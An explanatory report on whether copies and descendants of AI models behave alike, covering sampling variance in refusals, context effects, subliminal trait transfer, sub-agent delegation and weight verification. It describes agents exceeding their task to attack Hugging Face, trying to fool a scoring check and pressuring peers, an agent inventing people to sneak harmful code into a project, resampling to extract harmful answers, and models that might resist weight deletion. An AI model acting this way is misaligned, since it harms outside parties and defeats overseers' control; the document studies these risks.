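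The bad behaviour appeared more on some questions than others, and which questions these were depended partly on the starting model. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation in a model's later scores on individual questions using only its activations from before the narrow training. This resembles Chang and colleagues' finding that siblings have the same weak points, but it concerns a different behaviour, and each prediction covers only one starting model.

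Seemingly irrelevant features of the training data can also change the outcome. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, a small amount of good advice seemed to repair the model and protect it from the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the repaired model misaligned again. A laboratory that has to rewrite lost post-training data could therefore get a different model even if every new answer gives the same advice as the old one.

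## Experiments on exact copies and their descendants

Exact copies start with the same weights, so rounding errors during training can't make them differ. They can still behave differently because each instance randomly samples its own words and works in its own context. A copy that keeps learning also soon has different weights from its original.

### Random choices in a single model

A chat model calculates a score for every word that could come next. If word *i* has the score *zᵢ*, the software picks it with probability

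*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose a harmful request leaves only two likely openings, "Sorry" with a score of 4 and "Sure" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model opens with "Sure" in 4.7% of its replies. At 0.5, it does so in 0.25%. A reply that opens with "Sure" will often go on to help, so two instances with the same weights and prompt can make opposite decisions.

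In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by giving 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help. Larsen counted a request as a flip if its answers did not all get the same label.

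| Model | Flips at *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.3 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

These figures are higher than the chance that two instances will disagree, because each extra answer gives the model another opportunity to flip. A model that departs from its usual decision 2% of the time will flip on about 10% of requests if it answers each one five times, and on about 33% if it answers each one twenty times. Many flips are also minor. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 answers fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

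Claude, the model that labelled the answers, caused some of the flips. At a temperature of zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 of the requests, but Claude labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of them. The rest of the variation at this temperature probably comes from rounding. The software always picks the highest-scoring word, but tiny numerical differences can change which word that is when two scores are nearly tied. Llama gave identical answers to 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18%.

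The flips were concentrated where the rules are unclear. On 89% of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. On all 15 requests about self-harm, at least 16 did. A tester could therefore find that instances mostly agree on one topic but often disagree on another.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again. At least one of the 20 answers gave full help in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request. In half of those 454, an attacker would need about two attempts or fewer on average. Running many instances also makes a failure more likely, even without an attacker. If a model fails in one conversation out of 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent conversations is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

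Two copies with the same values can give different answers because each draws its words at random from the same probabilities. A tester who asks each copy a question once and gets different answers has therefore learned very little about whether the copies match.

### One set of weights under different instructions

Context can change the probabilities themselves. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, that had developed a preference for owls during further training. They asked each version 20 questions that required it to choose an animal, three times each. They then repeated the questions with a different system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context).

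| System prompt | Answers that mentioned an owl, out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Qwen's default, also used in the training | 38 |
| A statement that the model is ChatGPT, made by OpenAI | 3 |
| Empty | 0 |

The original Qwen model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers under the default prompt. A tester who left the system prompt empty would therefore have seen no sign that the three versions had acquired a preference.

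The preference for owls was still in the weights. Vo and colleagues worked out how training a model on text about owls shifts its activations, and found part of the same shift in all three versions on every question, even with an empty system prompt. They also subtracted the original model's activations from each version's and added the difference to the original's activations as it wrote. With a large addition and an empty system prompt, the original mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, averaged over the three versions.

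This is a narrow experiment on a harmless preference, and how much a trait depends on context may vary with how the model acquired it. Vo and colleagues also trained three models directly on text about owls, and those models still mentioned owls in 75% to 87% of their answers when the system prompt was empty.

An exact copy inherits the way the original responds to contexts, so it can behave differently in different contexts. Every exact copy of these three models will mention owls under one prompt but hardly ever under another. If an operator runs the original with the default prompt and a copy with an empty one, the two will answer differently even though the copy is exact.

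### Does context change values or only actions?

The owl experiment shows a change in behavior, but people disagree about whether context also changes a model's values. The forum post *AI identity is not tied to its model* argues that a large part of an agent's values comes from its context. It gives examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One agent spent nearly all its time there spreading hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. Another, Pith, moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, a different company's model, and described the change as "waking up in a different body".

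A commenter replied that the hadith agent's values had not changed. Developers train models to go along with what the user seems to want, and the model can infer that from a context full of hadith. Both explanations fit the hadith agent equally well, but their predictions differ when a context leads towards something the model was trained against. The commenter had put Claude Opus in a long conversation full of racist conspiracy theories, which he had written with a less restricted model, and asked it for the founding rules of a genocidal AI. Writing them would have fit the conversation, but Claude refused.

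That is one anecdote, and the commenter concedes that people can coax agents into bad behaviour by starting with small lapses and working up. The post's author also makes the good point in reply that even if training sets firm limits, Claude will support any religion or adapt to any culture depending on its context, which is enough to bring copies into conflict with each other.

The two views disagree less than they seem to. If a model refuses to help with weapons in many varied contexts, a tester has some reason to expect it to refuse in others, because its training strongly favored refusal. The tester has no such reason to expect two instances to take the same side in a dispute that the training left open.

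### What a model takes itself to be

A system prompt can also tell a model what it is. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper, discusses models that identify with a running instance, a set of weights, a character or a whole family of models. When a developer replaces one model with the next, a model that identifies with its weights might try to prevent their deletion, while one that identifies with the model family could treat the replacement as normal.

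In one of the paper's experiments, a range of models received identities and rated the prospect of switching to others. The results gave some evidence that models prefer coherent and informative identities. The forum post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extends this experiment to identities that contradict themselves. Models could consistently prefer to keep such an identity even when offered a coherent one. The effect was weaker but still present in more capable models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A model's preference for keeping an identity is therefore poor evidence that the identity describes it well.

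Hao and Ho had shown that training can change which other systems a model counts as itself. *The Artificial Self* also tested whether identity affects behavior, and found that a few sentences in the context telling a model to adopt a different identity could change its actions as much as giving it a different goal. A developer who rewrites a system prompt's description of the model's nature should therefore repeat the safety tests, even if every rule in the prompt stays the same.

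### Instances that launch other instances

So far, a person has chosen each instance's context. In tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, an instance can also write the context for others. A parent agent splits a job into parts and hands them to sub-agents.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary sub-agent, which starts with a fresh context, from a "fork", which inherits the parent's entire context. It recommends a fresh sub-agent for independent judgement and a fork for continuing the parent's line of reasoning elsewhere. If both run on the parent's weights, the fork begins as a copy of the parent in the same context, and the fresh sub-agent begins as a copy in a different context.

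Suppose a hospital tells a parent agent never to send patients' names outside the building, tests it thoroughly, and finds that it always obeys. The parent then asks a new sub-agent to get a second opinion on a scan from an outside laboratory but does not mention the rule. The sub-agent's training may still make it careful with medical data, but it can't follow an instruction it never received.

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system of personal AI agents in which the link between parent and sub-agent is basically a prompt. The parent describes the task in ordinary language, and the sub-agent interprets it in light of its own instructions and persona. The parent receives only the result, not the reasoning behind it. In the hospital's case, the parent might get back a useful second opinion with no sign that the sub-agent had sent a name to obtain it.

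Sub-agents inherit limits enforced by software more reliably than limits written in words. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes a set of rules under which sub-agents inherit the parent's tools and file permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. But the rules also require every prompt to a sub-agent to be self-contained, so a written instruction reaches the sub-agent only if the parent repeats it.

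Inherited permissions can also be too broad. The handbook warns that if the parent runs in one of several permissive modes, that mode overrides a stricter one set for the sub-agent. It advises users to prevent a reviewing sub-agent from editing files by restricting it to a list of allowed tools. It also recommends that every prompt to a sub-agent specify which actions are allowed and when to stop and report uncertainty.

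Small losses add up when sub-agents launch sub-agents of their own. If each agent has a 95% chance of passing a rule on, the rule has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five handoffs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) calls preserving constraints, authority, budgets and similar limits across delegation the central problem in combining agents. It adds that after a failure, even the most capable models can't reliably identify which agent made the decisive mistake.

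There is little evidence yet on how often constraints reach sub-agents. A direct test would be to give the parent a rule that its sub-agents would otherwise tend to break, let it delegate freely, and count the violations. A second group of sub-agents would receive the rule word for word. If only the first group often broke the rule, that would mean the parent had failed to pass it on. If both groups did, the sub-agents were ignoring the rule, and a better prompt might not fix that.

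### How a descendant can acquire a hidden trait

Sub-agents keep the weights of the model they run on, but descendants do not. A developer often makes a descendant by training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student may then acquire a trait that nobody can find in the text. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and a typical experiment has five steps:

1. Give a model a trait, such as a preference for owls, through further training or a system prompt. This model is the teacher.
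2. Have the teacher write something unrelated, such as thousands of sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any output that contains words, so that no reference to owls remains.
4. Train the student, usually a fresh copy of the model that the teacher was made from, on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal and compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

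Subliminal learning has occurred if the student names owls more often than the control does. The usual explanation is that the trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, and the student picks up the trait by learning to imitate those tendencies.

Cloud and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, linked it to the starting weights that teacher and student share. A short calculation shows why those might matter. Let *θ* be the starting weights and *θ* + *d* the teacher's weights, where *d* is a small change that produced the trait. Let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the model's outputs on the number task. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. A small training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's changes its weights by

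*s* = *ηJᵀJd*,

where *η* is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The direction of this step relative to the teacher's original change is given by

*d* · *s* = *η*|*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

Whatever the task, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it. If *d* made owls a more likely answer, *s* will tend to do so too. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the calculation no longer guarantees which way it will move.

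The experiments seemed to support this. Transfer mostly failed when Cloud and colleagues used students built from a different starting model than the teacher's, and they concluded that teacher and student had to share a starting model or at least behave very similarly. This would have reassured developers, who could have avoided hidden traits by training only on text from unrelated models.

### Transfer between models with different starts

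Tang and colleagues tested this conclusion with pairs of small models whose pretraining differed in known ways. They counted transfer as clear if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| What teacher and student share (Pythia models) | Runs with clear transfer | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
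| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row's 5,010 runs with clear transfer are more than chance would explain. Randomly shuffling the results produced more than 586 such runs only 5% of the time. Some traits also passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs, so transfer does not require a shared starting model. But among runs with clear transfer, the median rise was over 40 times larger when teacher and student started as the same model than when they shared neither their starting weights nor their data order.

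Some runs differed greatly from the median. In one, a student that shared neither starting weights nor pretraining text with its teacher became 61 percentage points more likely to name the animal. Results also differed between model families. Among OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights produced no more transfer than sharing neither.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the feature of the numbers that carries the trait. They made artificial sequences that matched how often the teacher used each number but were otherwise random. Pythia students trained on these sequences acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. In some models, then, a teacher can pass on much of its preference for an animal just by using certain numbers slightly more often, which a person reading the sequences would have no reason to notice.

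A student does not always acquire its teacher's trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city and measured how much this raised the students' preference for each of 30 possible answers. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75% of 900 comparisons, the student's preference for some other answer rose more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. In 56%, this was true of an answer from the same group as the favourite, such as a similar colour.

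Zhao and Zhong studied only harmless preferences, and only in students that started from the same model as their teacher. But if harmful traits spread the same way, a developer who finds a fault in a teacher should test its students for that fault and related ones.

### Traits over many generations

A descendant can also become a teacher. The three models that preferred owls, which Vo and colleagues tested under different system prompts, were each the last of ten generations in a separate line. Only the first teacher in each line trained on text about owls. It then wrote 30,000 number sequences, and a fresh copy of Qwen trained on the sequences that contained no words. That student wrote the sequences for the next student, and the later generations were trained the same way.

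Under the default system prompt, all of the first teachers' answers mentioned an owl. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth. The shift in activations faded more slowly and was still 58% as strong as the teacher's after ten generations, so a test of answers alone would overstate how much the trait had faded. Vo and colleagues could not tell whether the trait would eventually vanish or settle at a low level.

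The researchers chose two of the three lines because their teachers wrote unusually usable data, so a typical line might behave differently. Eight teachers trained in the same way with different seeds all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their sequences that contained no words ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In a separate line, so few sequences were usable that the first student never acquired the preference. Testing the teachers' answers could not have shown which teachers would pass the preference on.

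In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits can grow stronger when the training text openly expresses them. They gave a model one of seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, then trained a series of new models, each starting from the original weights and trained on the previous model's writing. Another model scored the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted it as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

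Traits mostly faded or held steady. When the models trained on documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, and small changes in the amount of data could remove it. In a separate experiment with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but almost disappeared by the sixth round when it had trained on 26. Where the trait grew, the writing usually got worse. One model reached nearly the maximum score for superstitious optimism by writing little except lucky emojis.

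The results changed when each round continued from the latest weights. In this experiment, Roe and colleagues trained models on pairs of answers in which the preferred one came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. Superstitious optimism and a gushing mystical tone grew over successive rounds, to an extreme in some runs, though most of the superstitious models still wrote coherently. When each round restarted from the original weights, these traits rarely grew, and any growth soon stopped. Restarting probably limits how far the weights can move, whereas continued training lets many small movements in the same direction add up.

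Companies also train deployed models further on new data about what users prefer. If users like flattery, each update could make the model slightly more flattering, and these changes could add up over many versions, as small errors do when each copy is made from the previous one. A developer can interrupt this by restarting from earlier weights.

### Copies that learn on the job

Copies can also diverge if each learns from its own work. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, gave small Qwen models a series of simulated tasks, mainly online shopping, and trained each model every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The experiments covered 127 separate histories, some lasting a simulated year. All models of the same size began with the same weights.

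In one experiment, five copies had the same starting weights, training method and type of judge. The judge, a separate model, rated each attempt by the user's reaction and counted polite thanks as success. Performance collapsed in three copies after they learned from these mislabeled failures on the first night, but not in the other two. With an improved judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five copies stayed close to the best achievable results for two weeks, then slowly declined.

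The larger the share of failed attempts among a copy's lessons, the worse it tended to perform at the end, with a rank correlation of −0.81 across 97 two-week histories. To predict how a copy will perform, an operator would therefore need a record of what it has learned from as well as a test of the original model. Users' reactions can't always show which attempts failed. In a set of customer-service tasks where the simulated customer couldn't see whether the job had been done, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Kongsilp measured skill rather than values, but a model that learns from satisfied customers could learn to mislead them in the same way, since a customer who doesn't notice a lie may be just as grateful.

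## What deployed copies have done

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, most of them running the same OpenAI model, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an internal environment, so the agents were not serving customers. But far more copies were running at once than in any of the experiments described so far, and two detailed reports make it possible to compare the agents' weights, instructions and conduct.

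### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages on a server they all used to install software.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

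About 95% of the attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The agents in the larger group were probably exact copies, but neither report confirms this. In its technical report, OpenAI describes locking away a family of saved versions of the research model, so the agents may not all have run the same one.

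Every agent was told that it had to use the specified flaw and that any other approach would fail, but the agents had different tasks, and some could work for much longer than others.

The agents behaved almost uniformly at the height of the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack took off, over 90% joined in, although some may have done so only briefly. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Over the whole period, a smaller share joined in (700 of 1,200), probably because many agents had stopped before the attack began or found the board after the attack had faded.

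The two models may have differed in how often their agents joined the attack. The transcripts selected because the agents used the board included 1,074 from the research model and 122 from Sol. If Sol accounted for 5% of the 700 attackers, about 35 of its 122 agents (29%) took part, compared with 62% of the research model's agents. The 5% is a rough estimate, and the Sol agents may have had different budgets or starting times, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

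### What set the participants apart

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board. Those that did usually had a task they could not complete. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as a solved one. An agent with an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat, which often led it to the shared server.

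Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI had let them reason for longer. The two factors are hard to separate, because an agent that can't solve its task has more reason to use up its whole allowance.

Both factors can differ between copies with the same weights. A tester who watched the research model work on solvable tasks with a small budget would probably have seen little of this behaviour, even though the copies that later attacked Hugging Face may have had the same weights.

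The weights still mattered, because training had given the model habits that its copies shared. OpenAI trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI later reviewed the training records, it found that agents had sometimes communicated through improvised channels and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became much more common over time. So all the copies probably started the test with some tendency to look for other agents, and their tasks and budgets affected which of them acted on it.

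After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and supporting software of a commercial product. (OpenAI identifies the product as ChatGPT in one part of its report and as Codex, its programming assistant, in another.) OpenAI does not give the underlying rates with this claim, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its test environment. But the direction of the result fits the controlled tests of context in the previous section.

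### What communication added

Some of the similarity between agents arose without communication. Before the main board existed, other agents had set up a different board on the same server, and the founder of the main board did not know about it. Two agents also seem to have separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Copies of one model that face the same problem can easily arrive at the same solution.

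The attack spread through messages. One agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and posted them. The next day it found a way to get data from Hugging Face's servers, and a second agent confirmed the method and shared it. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, with hundreds dropping other projects to join.

Messages also gave agents a reason to ignore their own objections. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The 700 participants are therefore not independent observations of how the model behaves. If an agent joined because others had, its decision is weaker evidence of what it would have done alone.

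Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about how the test was scored, 25 as having received an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers did not check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to be useful, and the board mattered mainly because agents learned from it that the attack was possible.

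Communication also led copies to take on different roles. The founder of the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became a coordinator. Nine of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received work traceable to the coordinator.

Some of this work involved experiments that were likely to make an agent fail its own task. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents close to the end of their budgets. One volunteer hesitated, but another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it apparently went ahead. But the agent that had first proposed one kind of experiment cancelled its own version because the risk to its task was too high. Each agent had been told to complete its own task, and goals that refer to the agent itself can put even perfect copies in conflict. That happened less here than one might expect, which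 may be partly because OpenAI trained the agents for teamwork.

The agents also shared a false belief. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without using the specified flaw, and they could have submitted these answers for full marks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI had no such check. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. Their agreement was poor evidence that the check existed, because they had similar or identical weights, relied on the same paper and read each other's messages.

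### Ten runs out of 122

A smaller incident shows how differently copies of one model can behave on similar tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests the capabilities of advanced models before their public release. In July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times on simulated computer networks, with the developers' filters against hacking switched off and open access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code.

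| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally prone to such actions and all the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The difference between the models may therefore be due in large part to a few runs.

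The differences between runs of Mythos 5 are just as important. It stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, so someone who had tried it five times could easily have seen nothing wrong. Its instructions also varied, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks this contributed to the violations, but some agents broke the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. Random word choice may explain part of the remaining variation, since an early decision can change what an agent sees and does afterwards.

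AISI could not tell when the agents understood that their actions affected real people. An agent that mistakes the internet for part of the simulation may have acceptable values, and its copies could behave well once they know it is real. There is more reason to distrust the copies of an agent that knows its targets are real.

### Same weights on faulty servers

In the AISI and OpenAI tests, the agents' surroundings influenced what they tried to do. The systems that run a model can also change its output. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explains why many users received worse answers from Claude that August and early September. The company runs its models on three kinds of processor, and three separate faults had appeared in the systems that serve the models.

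The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a question in English could produce an answer with Thai or Chinese characters. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular processor, and could corrupt the step that picks the most likely next words.

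None of these faults altered the weights. Two users could send the same request to the same model and get answers of different quality because their requests went to different servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the reports confusing to investigate. Anthropic's usual tests also did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

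These faults made Claude's answers worse without giving it new aims, but a similar fault could affect safety. Under the formula for choosing words in the previous section, a model that nearly always refuses a request could start to grant it if an error in the serving software removed "Sorry" from the likely openings of a reply.

### One mistake across a fleet

Copies can also fail together when nothing is wrong with the equipment. In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was injured. Waymo announced a recall in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), explaining that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup stayed at an odd angle to the tow truck.

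The two cars ran the same driving software, encountered nearly the same scene and made the same error, which could happen without any communication between them. The second collision gave little new information about how common such errors were because it had the same cause as the first.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and each would misjudge 1% of unusual vehicles. If every car has different software and makes its mistakes independently, about ten cars will misjudge any particular vehicle. If all the cars have the same software, they will all judge 99% of unusual vehicles correctly, and every car that meets one of the other 1% will misjudge it. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but with shared software the errors come in clusters.

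Uniformity also makes copies easier to repair. Waymo began sending out a correction nine days after the collisions and had updated its whole fleet by mid-January, before it announced the recall of 444 vehicles in February. Teaching 444 human drivers to recognise a badly towed truck would have taken longer and worked less reliably.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, lists several ways Claude differs from a human professional. One is that copies of a model generation share the same weights, so their choices are "highly correlated" and "consistent mistakes compound". A doctor with poor judgement about when to break a patient's confidence can harm only her own patients, but a model with the same weakness may repeat the mistake in every similar conversation. This is Anthropic's reasoning, not a measurement, and it doesn't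 specify how similar two conversations must be for a mistake to recur.

The incidents suggest that whether copies act alike depends on how much differences in their contexts affect the decision. The Waymo cars had nearly the same input and made the same error. The Mythos 5 agents began with similar tasks, but their instructions, early choices and the materials they found online differed, and most of them behaved acceptably. The agents on OpenAI's message board had different tasks but read the same news and requests. This made their contexts more alike, which probably helps explain why so many of them reached the same decision. Isolating copies from each other can therefore make their failures less correlated, even if they have the same weights.

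### Gaps in the record

None of these incidents had a control group. To measure the message board's effect, OpenAI would have to run the same agents on the same tasks without letting them communicate. It would also have to give a different model the same tasks, budgets and messages to measure the effect of the weights. In the actual incident, the research model, impossible tasks, large budgets and message board were all present together. OpenAI's comparison with production settings comes closest to a controlled test, but it changed both the prompt and the supporting software.

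The evidence also depended on what OpenAI selected. The first 285 or so transcripts it gave Wijk and colleagues covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. A later set covered over 90%, and the researchers substantially revised their account. But that set came from agents that had used the board, so it provides little evidence about the tens of thousands that had not. OpenAI also agreed in advance which questions and dates the review would cover, and the questions did not include whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the published report, although the researchers state that, except where noted, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

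Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

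Companies have little reason to publish a detailed investigation when thousands of copies run without trouble, so public reports overrepresent failures. They also leave out failures that nobody notices. AISI learned of its incident from a security monitor that flagged unusual traffic, rather than from watching the agents as they worked, and is now checking its earlier tests for similar behaviour.

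## Checking that a copy is the model that was tested

Neither report on the Hugging Face attack confirms that the research model's agents all ran the same weights. Someone with access to the files could check within minutes whether copies have the same weights, but a customer who sees only a model's replies has to rely on statistics. If someone has trained the model again, its weights will usually differ, so a checker has to examine its training records instead.

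### Comparing files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, so there are about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. If testers record the hash of the weights they tested, anyone with a second file can hash it and compare the two hashes.

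The check takes very little computing time. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) hashed the 8 billion weights of a Llama model, plus twice as much data from its training, in about 15 seconds on an Apple processor.

A mismatch between two models' hashes doesn't show how much the models differ. Storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory changes the hash completely, even if the model behaves almost as before. A match covers only the weights file, so testers who also want to check that the instructions and serving software are unchanged must hash those separately. The testers also need to hash the weights file themselves. If they used the model only through the company's website and the company supplied the hash, a match shows only that the copy is the file the company named, which may not be the one they tested.

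### Asking the hardware

A company can hold the right file and run a different one. Remote attestation is a way for a distant computer to prove what it has loaded, and it typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the processor and publishes a matching public key.
2. When the computer starts, the processor hashes the first program before running it. That program hashes the next one, and the last program in the chain hashes the weights as it loads them.
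3. The checker sends a new random number. The processor uses its secret key to sign a report containing this number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The checker uses the public key to verify the signature, then compares the hashes with those of the tested system.

The checker never has to see the weights, which makes the method attractive to companies that keep them secret. But Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one processor. Running in protected mode also slows the processor.

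Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider whether rival states could rely on such features. Some versions are already common in AI chips, but a state may not trust the chips' supplier, and chips that prove insecure may need replacing. Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved software problem how to confirm what code a chip ran and where it kept the model if the operator tries to disguise both. They recommend backing up attestation with separate devices that record the traffic between chips or measure their power use.

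### Comparing replies

Most customers have neither the file nor the hardware. For them, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only replies. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates

MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)].

Here *p* and *p*′ are two replies from the trusted copy to one prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two replies from the service to that prompt, and E is the average. Apart from a scaling factor, *k* counts the positions where two replies have the same character. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.

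Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and one from each match at 11. The result is 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If both sources ran the same model with the same settings, the three averages would be equal apart from chance, so the result would be close to zero. To judge whether 4 is too large to be chance, the customer shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result of 4 or more, the customer concludes that the sources differ.

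Gao and colleagues tried the test on models with known changes, asking each to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia. With about 10 replies per passage, the test detected a change in a median of 77.4% of trials. The changes were reduced numerical precision and watermarking, which slightly biases a model's word choices so that its text can be recognised later. The test was much less likely to detect a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers alone. It could also detect further training on an unrelated subject. After just 42 training steps on programming examples, the test detected the change from a model's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time.

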